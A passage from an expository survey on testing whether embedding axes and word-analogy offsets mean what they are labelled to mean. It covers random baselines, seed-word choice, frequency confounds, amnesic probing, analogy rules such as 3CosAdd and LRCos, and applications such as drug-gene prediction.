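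Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are often neighbours. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster farthest out in a given direction differs between collections.

The annotators could name any pattern, including sentence length, which is easier than spotting an intruder. In Musil and Mareček's intrusion test, people did only somewhat better than guessing on raw word2vec axes. Random directions therefore don't look meaningful in every test, but the BERT result shows why annotators who judge an axis should also judge some random directions.

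We can detect the illusion by checking the axis on a second collection of texts or by looking at words from the rest of the axis. For example, if nine of the top ten words are jobs, we could take 100 words from each tenth of the ranking and count the jobs. On a real jobs axis, the share of jobs should fall steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If the share is high at the very top and uniformly lower everywhere else, the axis separates one cluster of words but doesn't order the rest of the vocabulary by how closely each word relates to jobs.

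### A jobs feature for the word *tasks*

Another test for sparse autoencoders compares trained models with copies that have random weights. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on both, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge which marked words activated it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. When Heap and colleagues instead fed a trained model fresh noise for every token, the scores fell almost to chance.

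One feature from a random copy had a label about "tasks, responsibilities or jobs". In all three of its published top examples, the feature activated on the token *tasks*. The label can score well because *tasks* fits it, but nothing suggests that the feature responds to *duties* or *profession*. A random network can produce such a feature because it still turns each token into a distinctive vector.

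A measure of how widely the activation spreads over different tokens did separate the models. If a share p of a feature's total activation falls on each token, its entropy is

H = −(sum over tokens of p · log₂ p)

A feature that responds only to *tasks* has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not in the random copies. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the average label score doesn't show whether autoencoders find anything real in trained models.

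In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. The respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting a concept with a classifier that used a few features, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing the model's answers. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four popular designs reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

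The restricted versions were still partly trained, however. In one, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could determine up to 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of its squared length, which is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. The other versions also learned some of their parts. The comparison shows that learning the rest barely improves the usual scores, but not that random directions alone would score as well.

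### Changing the seed words

The third test is to rebuild the axis from different words for the same concept. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited studies of bias in text. One set for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, so it would link housework to women in almost any text.

Antoniak and Mimno compared six published sets of words for women by measuring how close each set was to a list of unpleasant words in embeddings trained on book reviews. One set contained words like *sister* and *daughter*, while another contained *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*. With some sets, reviews of history books and biographies differed clearly from reviews of romances, but with others the difference wasn't significant. A researcher could therefore reach either conclusion by choosing a different set of words for women. Permutation tests can't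 detect this problem because they only reshuffle the chosen seeds.

Good separation between two seed sets isn't enough either. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the vocabulary along each axis and measured the distance between the average ranks of its two seed sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored only 0.05, partly because both contained *harris* and *robinson*. But sets built around *mile* and *example* scored almost 1, although "miles to examples" isn't a meaningful scale. Erk and Apidianaki mention another check that compares each seed word with an axis built from the others. It can find a seed that doesn't fit the others, but not a flaw that all the seeds share.

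For some methods, the pairing of the seeds also matters. One common method applies PCA to differences such as *man* − *woman*. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, the first component no longer explained much more of the variance than the others, but shuffling pairs for social class, such as *richest* and *poorest*, made the first component explain more of it.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the male words differ from the female ones by a vector **g**, and the adults differ from the children by a perpendicular vector **a**:

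| pairs | differences | average |
|---|---|---|
| *man–woman, boy–girl* | **g** and **g** | **g** |
| *man–girl, boy–woman* | **g** + **a** and **g** − **a** | **g** |

An axis based on the average difference, as in semantic projection, is the same for both pairings. But PCA finds the direction along which the differences have the largest sum of squares. With the second pairing, this sum is 2|**g**|² along **g** and 2|**a**|² along **a**, so if **a** is longer, the "gender" axis becomes an age axis.

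### Common words and rare words

Word frequency is a common rival explanation because lists of familiar examples contain few rare words. Suppose 80% of job words are common but only 20% of other words are, and an axis does nothing except separate common words from rare ones. If we count ties as half, its score for jobs is

0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

This axis would score well on held-out words and on a second list of familiar jobs. But its score would fall to 0.5 if we compared job words only with equally common words.

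*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) used tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas to measure how close names typical of Black and white Americans were to pleasant and unpleasant words. The resulting score correlated at 0.23 with the average result of a reaction-time test of racial bias in the same areas. Controlling for poverty, education, population and region reduced this association only to 0.22, but controlling for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones reduced it to 0.06. Embeddings tend to put rare words near negative ones, so the score indicated more bias where Black names were rare.

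Since name frequency is linked to where Black Americans live, controlling for it statistically might also remove some real association. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested the effect of frequency more directly. They randomly shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, which kept their frequencies but destroyed their contexts, and trained new embeddings on the result. Common words still scored as more male than female in both word2vec and GloVe, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. They suggest that this happens because male words are more common, with 11.8 million uses of *he* and 3.5 million of *she*. A score based on PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency.

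Another control is to shuffle labels only among words of similar frequency. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict which internal states of a language model lead to success on a task. Success rates vary with a state's position, so the probes could make these predictions by detecting position alone. The control probes therefore learned from labels shuffled within each position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

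The way researchers build an axis can also introduce word frequency into it. In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) used brain recordings from 12 people listening to stories. A regression predicted the recordings from each word's frequency, its part of speech and a measure based on GPT embeddings. Andric averaged the predictions for each word and used ICA to find 20 axes. Axis 15 had a correlation of 0.51 with word frequency, which fell to 0.19 when Andric rebuilt the axes without the frequency input. He therefore describes the axis as supervised rather than emergent. The drop isn't surprising, because ICA received the regression's predictions instead of the recordings. Every axis was therefore a combination of the regression's inputs, including frequency.

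Andric's check on animacy shows how to test a label against other explanations. After he removed the influence of frequency, predictability and word length, animate and inanimate words still differed by 0.53 standard deviations on axis 2. On axis 15, they differed by only 0.13, which was no longer statistically significant.

Part of speech and topic need similar checks. Almost all job words are nouns, so the comparison words should be nouns too. To check for topic, we can use words that appear in the same texts as job words but don't name jobs, such as *salary*, *office* and *promotion*.

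### Training again

Because retraining can rotate the embedding, we rebuild the axis from the same seed words each time and compare the scores that words get.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings for each of six combinations of text and algorithm, changing only the random seed. Most words had fairly consistent gender scores across seeds, with agreement above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical results. For word2vec trained on Wikipedia, agreement fell below 0.5 for 0.01% of 10,000 common words and 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Scores from three different formulas agreed less well than scores from different seeds, so researchers should choose a formula before they see the results.

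Directions that a method finds without seed words may be less reliable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can behave similarly without having reproducible features. An axis that reappears in every run can still have the wrong label. For example, an axis that tracks word frequency should reappear whatever its label, because word frequencies don't change between runs.

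### Taking the axis away

Any claim that a system uses an axis requires the last test. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes three conditions: the model's vectors must contain the property, removing it must hurt performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and adding it back should restore performance.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. For each property, they repeatedly removed the directions that a linear classifier used, as *Null It Out* did for gender, until a new classifier did hardly better than always choosing the most common answer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word:

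| property removed | directions removed | word prediction before (%) | after (%) | after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| grammatical relation | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The second row shows why the random comparison matters. Removing grammatical relations did a lot of damage, but removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors did almost as much. In the third row, a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information did no harm.

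Accuracy started high in this version of the test because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it from 57.7% to 56.9%, a slightly larger drop than from removing random directions.

Many researchers remove only one direction, but a property can survive in others, as attempts to remove gender also show. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a vector that contains the same value twice, (y, y). If the probe reads the first number and we delete it, a new probe can still read y from the second. If the system uses the first number, its performance collapses even though the information is still there, and if it uses the second, its performance doesn't change even though it depends on y. Neither result shows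 whether the system needs the information.

In Jiang's experiments, new probes recovered their original accuracy after he removed one direction. He then removed directions until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy as a result, but less than 3% when he removed the same number of random directions. For the jobs axis, we should therefore train a new probe after each removal and report how well it still identifies job words. A non-linear probe might still identify them after linear probes fail.

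A drop in performance doesn't confirm the label by itself, because the effect must also match the label. If the axis is about jobs, removing it should hurt the recognition of sentences about work but not of place names, and adding it to a model's internal state should produce more talk about jobs. When Andric added axis 15 to the states of a small language model, the words it used became more common by 0.92 standard deviations, while a random direction had no effect. This supports the label "frequency". It doesn't support the label "pleasantness", although the axis also correlated weakly (0.11) with how pleasant words are.

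### When a flawed axis is good enough

An axis doesn't need to pass all six tests to be useful. Someone exploring an unfamiliar collection of texts may only want ideas about what to read next, and can check each idea in the texts. For that, the axis's top words need to suggest good ideas more often than the top words of random directions do.

An axis can be useful for prediction even if its label is wrong. For example, an axis labeled "jobs" that actually measures whether a word refers to a person could still pick out the job words from a list where all the other words are objects. Prediction requires the first two tests, and the held-out words must be the same kind of words the axis will be used on. We should also compare the axis with a simple predictor such as word frequency. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) fits axes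 to human ratings and uses them to estimate the animacy of intransitive verbs. Accuracy on held-out verbs is better evidence for that use than accuracy on nouns.

Claims about what a text or society associates with jobs need the first five tests, because a different seed list or a frequency effect could reverse the conclusion. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) uses several such checks in a study of Chinese posts about fitness. It compares the axis scores with human judgements and with a simpler word-list method, and checks that the axes keep a stable direction over time.

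Researchers who want to explain why a system gave an answer also need the sixth test. Those who only want to change the system's output don't need a correct label, but they still have to compare the change with the effect of random directions and check for side effects.

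## Predicting a missing word by analogy

The axes in the previous sections give every word a score. The offset between two word vectors is also a direction, but people mostly use it to get from one word to another. If the offset from *man* to *king* equals the offset from *woman* to *queen*, the four vectors form a parallelogram, and adding the offset to *woman* should lead to *queen*.

### Rat is to pig as goat is to what?

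Psychologists had this idea forty years before word2vec. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, treated concepts as points in a space. To solve "A is to B as C is to what?", they added the step from A to B to the point for C, which gives the ideal answer

I = C + B − A

The best available answer is the concept closest to the ideal answer, I. They illustrated this with eight kinship terms, each with three coordinates of 0 or 1. If the coordinates stand for sex, generation and whether the relative is outside the immediate family, *son* is (0, 0, 0), *daughter* is (1, 0, 0) and *uncle* is (0, 1, 1). The ideal answer to "Son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" is then (1, 1, 1), which is *aunt*.

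Rumelhart and Abrahamson tested this with a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals, which the psychologist Nancy Henley had computed from people's ratings of how different the animals were. Thirty-five students solved 30 problems, each with four options at different distances from the ideal point. For *rat : pig :: goat : ?*, the options were *chimpanzee*, *cow*, *rabbit* and *sheep*, and *cow* was the best answer. Students' first choice was the option nearest the ideal point 71% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The appeal of an option at distance d fell roughly as e^(−2.9d). Predictions from this rule correlated at 0.93 with the number of students who chose each option, but they had estimated the 2.9 from the same choices.

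The model also predicts that people given the same options will choose the same answers to *gorilla : deer :: bear : ?* and *beaver : sheep :: dog : ?*, because the two analogies have almost the same ideal point. A second experiment supported this.

A map of animals built from similarity ratings is a favourable case for comparing relations by their offsets. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) collected more than 5,000 comparisons between word pairs from ten kinds of relation, and found that people's judgements break rules that every distance obeys. For example, the distance between two offsets is the same in both directions, but people's ratings of how similar two relations are can depend on which pair comes first. No model that measures the similarity of relations by the distance between offsets can match all of these judgements.

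### King minus man plus woman

With word embeddings, nobody has to collect ratings to build the map. To answer "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?", a program computes *king* − *man* + *woman*, removes those three words from the candidates and returns the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. For a question "a is to b as c is to what?", the rule is to choose the word d that maximises

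3CosAdd: cos(d, b − a + c)

If all vectors have length 1, this gives the same ranking as

cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

because the length of b − a + c is the same for every candidate. The program is therefore looking for a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* but not to *man*.

One large term can dominate this sum. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (2014), Levy and Goldberg give the example *London : England :: Baghdad : ?*, for which the sum favoured *Mosul* over *Iraq*. *Mosul* is very similar to *Baghdad*, which makes up for its lack of similarity to *England*. They proposed multiplying the similarities instead:

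3CosMul: s(d, b) · s(d, c) / (s(d, a) + ε)

Here s is the cosine moved to the range from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. These invented cosines show how the two rules can disagree:

| | with *England* | with *Baghdad* | with *London* | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Iraq | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

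A product rewards a candidate that does reasonably well on both counts.

### Learning the right kind of answer

A single example pair is a noisy guide. The offset from *Japan* to *Tokyo* contains the relation between a country and its capital, but also everything else that distinguishes those two words. Set-based methods use many example pairs. LRCos, which Aleksandr Drozd and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a logistic regression to tell the words on the right of the pairs (the capitals) from those on the left (the countries). It then scores each candidate d for a query c by

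(probability that d is a right-hand word) × cos(d, c)

Suppose the query is *France*. *Paris* might have a 0.95 probability of being a capital and a cosine of 0.6 with *France*, for a score of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. *Tokyo* has the same probability but a cosine of only 0.2, so it scores 0.19. *Belgium* has a cosine of 0.7 but a probability of only 0.05, so it scores 0.035.

Dufter and Schütze replaced the logistic regression with a single axis, which they found with DensRay or an SVM. Their method, IntCos, rescales the candidates' positions on this axis to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each position by the candidate's cosine. In a second version, they removed the axis before computing the cosines.

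They compared the methods on the two standard test sets. The Google set has 19,544 questions about capitals, family words and grammar, among other things. BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, covers 40 relations in four groups. Dufter and Schütze held out one pair at a time, kept its words out of training entirely, and searched the first 80,000 words of each embedding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using DensRay and the original cosines for IntCos:

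| | fastText, LRCos | fastText, IntCos | word2vec, LRCos | word2vec, IntCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATS: inflections, such as plurals | 97 | 97 | 88 | 88 |
| BATS: word building, such as adding *-less* | 80 | 81 | 44 | 51 |
| BATS: facts, such as capitals | 45 | 41 | 34 | 35 |
| BATS: lexical relations, such as synonyms | 26 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Google, average over relations | 89 | 91 | 87 | 88 |

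Neither method is consistently better. Removing the axis before computing the cosines raised IntCos to 55% on word building with word2vec, but it usually lowered the score. The kind of relation matters far more than the method, and the easiest relations are those where the spelling reveals the answer. Because fastText uses word fragments, *life* and *lifeless* share part of their representation from the start. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, note that anyone can complete *try : trying :: zoop : ?* without knowing what *zoop* means. They argue that both test sets consist largely of such questions and are therefore poor tests of human-like reasoning. By contrast, an analogy such as *planet : sun :: electron : nucleus* requires finding a relation, here orbiting, shared by pairs that otherwise have little in common.

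LRCos and IntCos also don't use offsets. They select a word of the right kind near the query. Their accuracy isn't evidence that word pairs form parallelograms, because they could answer every question correctly even if the offsets from countries to capitals all pointed in different directions.

### Words as bundles of attributes

Nothing in the training objective of word2vec or GloVe mentions parallelograms, so the success of 3CosAdd needs an explanation. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, start from the idea that a word is a bundle of yes-or-no attributes. With the two attributes *royal* and *male*, and +1 for yes and −1 for no, *king* is (1, 1), *queen* is (1, −1), *man* is (−1, 1) and *woman* is (−1, −1). Then *king* − *man* + *woman* is

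(1, 1) − (−1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (1, −1)

which is exactly *queen*. It remains to explain why vectors learned from text should behave in the same way.

Korchinski and colleagues assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, a match on an attribute multiplies the number of times two words occur together by 1 + s, and a mismatch multiplies it by 1 − s. The strength s lies between 0 and 1 and differs between attributes. Suppose s is 0.6 for *royal* and 0.2 for *male*, and consider how often each word occurs near *prince*, which is both:

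| | observed count ÷ chance count | PMI (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 | 0.652 |
| man | 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 | −0.734 |
| woman | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | −1.139 |
| queen | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 | 0.247 |

In the PMI column, *king* − *man* + *woman* is 0.652 + 0.734 − 1.139 = 0.247, the value for *queen*. In the column of ratios, the same sum gives 1.76 instead of 1.28. The logarithm turns the product of the attributes' effects into a sum, so each attribute adds its own amount whatever the others are. For words i and j with attributes α,

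PMI(i, j) = constant + sum over attributes k of γ_k · α_k(i) · α_k(j)

where γ_k = ½ log[(1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k)]. For any fixed context word j, this is linear in the attributes of i. Every column of the PMI table therefore satisfies the analogy, and so do vectors built from the table's leading eigenvectors.

### When more dimensions help and when they hurt

The model also predicts how analogies depend on the number of dimensions in the vectors. The leading eigenvectors capture the strongest attributes. In the example, *royal* is stronger than *male*, so an embedding that captures only one attribute would put *king* and *queen* at the same point, and the analogy works only once there is a dimension for gender.

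If we build the vectors from the raw ratios instead of PMI, adding dimensions eventually makes the predictions worse. In the model, the ratios contain patterns that PMI doesn't, such as the product of the two attributes, which is 1 for *king* and *woman* and −1 for *man* and *queen*. On this dimension, *king* − *man* + *woman* is 1 − (−1) + 1 = 3, far from *queen* at −1.

Korchinski and colleagues tested these predictions on the Google questions, using co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words from Wikipedia. Vectors built from the logarithms were more accurate than those built from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added.

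Some of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. It requires a word for every combination of attributes, or 4,096 words for 12 attributes. But in a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked well after the researchers kept only a random 15% of the words and added noise to the counts. They also describe a version in which a word can be neutral on an attribute, as *table* is on gender. The model leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that depend on other attributes.

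The assumption that the attributes are independent is more serious, because the exact analogies follow directly from it. The Wikipedia results agree with its consequences but don't test it separately. The assumption also seems to fit some relations better than others. *King* and *queen* differ on the same attribute as *man* and *woman*, but going from *flower* to *tulip* adds different attributes than going from *tree* to *oak*. This may be one reason accuracy on the lexical relations in BATS is so low.

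### Deleting the king and queen sentences

In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed the word pairs that exemplify a relation, such as *king* and *queen*, from the training text, and the analogies still worked. This suggests that an embedding can learn the relation without sentences that mention both words.

The attribute model explains why. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words, and its PMI table has 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells. Removing every pair that differs only in gender changes one cell in each row, or 0.4% of the table. The other 255 cells in the row for *king* still reflect its gender, for example in how often the word occurs with *father* and *actress*. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked out the corresponding cells in the Wikipedia table, accuracy on the analogies hardly fell.

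### Two earlier explanations

Earlier theories begin with a condition on the text. For any context word x, the ratio of its probability near *king* to its probability near *queen* should be about the same as the ratio for *man* and *woman*:

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales, in *Analogies Explained* (2019), interpret the analogy as a paraphrase, meaning that *king* and *woman* together should predict similar contexts to *queen* and *man* together. From this they derive the vector equation, with error terms for imperfect paraphrases and for words that do not occur independently. The attribute model gives a reason why the paraphrase works, because each pair contains one royal and one commoner, and one male and one female.

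Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2019), use geometry. They show that the distance between two word vectors depends on

PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

where p(x, y) is the probability of the two words occurring together. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so this quantity must be the same for *king* and *queen* as for *man* and *woman*, and the same for *king* and *man* as for *queen* and *woman*. The four vectors must also lie in one plane.

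This proof assumes that the embedding reproduces the whole PMI table exactly, and its condition depends on how often *king* and *queen* occur together. The deletion experiments suggest that this frequency hardly matters in practice. The two results are compatible because real embeddings only approximate the table, mostly keeping the broad patterns that many cells share. Of the three accounts, only Korchinski and colleagues' predicts which analogies need more dimensions, but it uses a much simplified model of words.

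### Which gene does this drug target?

Analogies have uses beyond test sets. Yamagiwa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting drug-gene relations via analogy tasks with word embeddings*, used them to predict which genes encode the proteins a drug acts on. They trained a 300-dimensional skip-gram embedding on about 35 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, after replacing the different names for each drug and gene with a single identifier. They took 5,968 known pairs of drugs and target genes from a public database.

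Instead of relying on one example, they averaged the offsets of all the known pairs:

v = average of (gene − drug)

For each drug, they ranked 51,057 genes by the cosine between the gene's vector and drug + v, after subtracting the average gene vector from both. Any of the drug's known targets, three on average, counted as a correct answer. In a second version, they computed a separate v for each biological pathway, a group of genes and drugs involved in the same process.

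| % correct | all drugs, first answer | all drugs, top ten | by pathway, first answer | by pathway, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random target genes | 2.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| average offset | 30.0 | 68.6 | 58.9 | 86.2 |
| TransE | 57.1 | 68.9 | 75.2 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1 | 86.7 | 70.3 | 86.8 |

The random guesses favour genes that many drugs target. TransE also adds a relation vector to a drug vector, but it learns all its vectors from the known pairs. The comparison with TransE is rough because its scores come from a held-out fifth of the pairs and its candidates were limited to genes and drugs with known relations. In a separate comparison using small amounts of training data, the average offset did better than TransE.

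When Yamagiwa and colleagues computed v as the average of all genes minus the average of all drugs, instead of using known pairs, the share of correct first answers fell from 30.0% to 12.5%. The offset from known pairs therefore does more than move from the region of drugs to the region of genes.

They describe the method as comparable to large language models, but this holds only for the top ten answers with pathway offsets. The comparison favored those offsets in two ways. GPT-4o was not told the pathway, and each offset was averaged over pairs that included the ones being tested. Including them hardly matters with 5,968 pairs, but it matters more for the ErbB pathway, which has only 34.

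Random genes are also too weak a baseline for the pathway results. In the ErbB pathway, 10 of the 19 drugs target the gene EGFR, so answering "EGFR" every time would be right for 53% of them. Yamagiwa and colleagues list their predictions for 14 of these drugs. The top prediction is correct for seven, the same number as "EGFR" would get right. The offset uses information about the individual drug, because it correctly gives ABL1 for bosutinib and nilotinib, but comparing it with always answering each pathway's most common target would show how much that information adds.

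### Predicting relations before anyone writes about them

A split by publication year avoids testing on the pairs that built the offset. Yamagiwa and colleagues trained an embedding on abstracts up to a given year and computed v from pairs that had already appeared together in an abstract. They then tried to predict the pairs that first appeared together later, leaving out each drug's already known targets:

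| abstracts up to | drugs tested | first answer correct (%) | random (%) | correct answer in top ten (%) | random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 288 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 41.0 | 25.3 |
| 2000 | 325 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 39.7 | 12.3 |
| 2010 | 189 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 34.4 | 6.4 |
| 2015 | 131 | 10.7 | 0.9 | 32.8 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 48 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 27.1 | 8.1 |

These results are much lower than the 30.0% and 68.6% above, but they are more convincing. The random guesses were drawn from genes that were already known targets or would later become targets, so this baseline used some information about the future. For 2020, the 2.1% represents a single drug. For 1975 and 1980, when few genes were available to choose from, random guessing did better than the offset in the top ten.

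The relation between a drug and a gene may have been reported in the body of a paper or in a patent before any abstract mentioned the two together. Pathway offsets raised the share of correct first answers to between 24% and 37% for cut-offs from 1990 to 2015. But the pathways come from a present-day database, and a drug's place in a pathway may depend on knowing its target.

In materials science, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained word2vec on research abstracts for *Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature* (2019). One of their analogies is

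ferromagnetism − NiFe + IrMn ≈ antiferromagnetism

where NiFe and IrMn are alloys with those two kinds of magnetism. As Yamagiwa and colleagues recount, analogies correctly predicted 60.1% of 29,046 relations, ranging from 71.4% for the names of chemical elements to 18.7% for the names of crystal structures.

Tshitoyan and colleagues also split the literature by year for a different task. They ranked materials by their cosine with the word *thermoelectric*, which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Among materials not yet studied as thermoelectrics, the 50 highest-ranked were about eight times as likely as the others to be studied as such within five years. This result depends only on similarity and involves no offsets, although it is sometimes cited alongside the analogies.

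### Arithmetic inside language models

In a language model, an offset can appear in the stored token vectors or in the internal states. In the stored vectors, spelling can interfere with the analogy. Because of the letter axes that Liu and Han found in Qwen, the step from *king* to *queen* includes a change of initial from K to Q, which the step from *man* to *woman* need not include.

The evidence for arithmetic is more direct inside a model's layers. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters as they completed patterns such as *Poland : Warsaw :: China : Beijing*. On tasks involving capitals, upper-case letters and past tenses, the researchers found that an important step often amounted to adding a vector to the model's internal state, which changed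 its leading candidate, for example from a country to its capital. The models used this step for facts they had learned in training, but not for answers they could copy from the prompt.

Eric Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), extracted vectors for whole tasks. They gave a model several examples of a task, such as finding opposites, and averaged the outputs of a few of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. Adding the result to the model's state in a different context could make it perform the task there. They even tried parallelograms of tasks:

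capital of the last country in a list = last item + capital of the first country − first item

Each phrase here stands for a task's vector. Only some of these combinations worked. The experiments show that adding a vector changes what the model does, which a correct answer from 3CosAdd doesn't show. But the vector comes from the model's processing of a task, so it doesn't imply that the stored vectors of countries and capitals form parallelograms.

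Joshua Peterson and colleagues found in 2020 that the parallelogram captured people's most common answers to analogies, but that similarity to the third word better predicted the full range of answers. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemma 3, and had 390 people rate more than 4,000 completed analogies from 1 to 7.

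Five of the six models scored slightly higher than people, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. For *enigma : puzzlement :: explosion : ?*, the models' answer, *shock*, was rated 6.38, and the best human answer, *chaos*, 5.62. The models' overall advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, because many rare, poor answers had lowered the human average. Among the common answers, those that fitted the parallelogram better still got higher ratings, whether they came from people or models. People may therefore recognise answers that fit the parallelogram more reliably than they produce them.

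Liu and colleagues measured the parallelograms in GloVe, not in the language models. A model could give answers that fit those parallelograms because it learned from similar text, without adding or subtracting vectors.

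## What a correct analogy does and does not show

The standard rule for completing an analogy such as *man : king :: woman : ?*, 3CosAdd, picks the word closest to *king* − *man* + *woman*. A correct answer of *queen* doesn't prove that the two offsets match, because *queen* could be the closest word for other reasons, such as being a near neighbour of one of the words in the question. Several controls can separate these explanations.

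### Leaving out the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, took the 14 kinds of question in the Google set and changed the rule in several ways. For a question "a is to b as c is to what?" with the correct answer d, the controls are:

| change | the program looks for the word nearest to | what the control isolates |
|---|---|---|
| allow a, b and c as answers | c + b − a | whether the offset is enough to leave c behind |
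| drop the offset | c | whether d is just the nearest neighbour of c |
| drop a | b + c | whether resembling both b and c is enough |
| flip the offset | c − (b − a) | whether the direction of the offset matters |
| reverse the question | d + a − b, with c as the answer | whether success depends on which words lie nearby |

Studies normally exclude a, b and c from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word was c in 93% of cases and b in 5%. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to solve analogies, since a person wouldn't repeat a word from the question. But it hides how rarely the offset leads to a new word. The exclusion also affects the gender analogies about *doctor* and *computer programmer*, which the next section covers.

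On plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was the right answer 70% of the time. *Bananas* is usually close to *banana*, so the program doesn't need an example such as *car : cars*. Even with the offset reversed, the program got 45% right. In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) reported a gain of only about 10 points from using the full rule on plurals.

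Plurals are an extreme case. Linzen compared three word2vec embeddings that differed in how many neighbouring words they used as context. These are their overall accuracies, with the last two columns worked out from the differences he reports:

| context words on each side | full rule | without a | nearest neighbour of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

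The offset clearly helps overall. The embedding with the lowest accuracy gains the most from it and so has the best evidence for consistent offsets, but ranking embeddings by accuracy alone would put it last.

### Asking the question backwards

Reversing the questions about well-known capitals cut accuracy from 0.90 to 0.53, and reversing those about US cities and their states cut it from 0.69 to 0.17. If every capital had the same offset to its country, a program could go from *Greece* to *Athens* as easily as from *Athens* to *Greece*.

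The offsets fit equally well in both directions. The distances by which the two sums miss their targets are the lengths of

forward: (c + b − a) − d

backward: (d + a − b) − c

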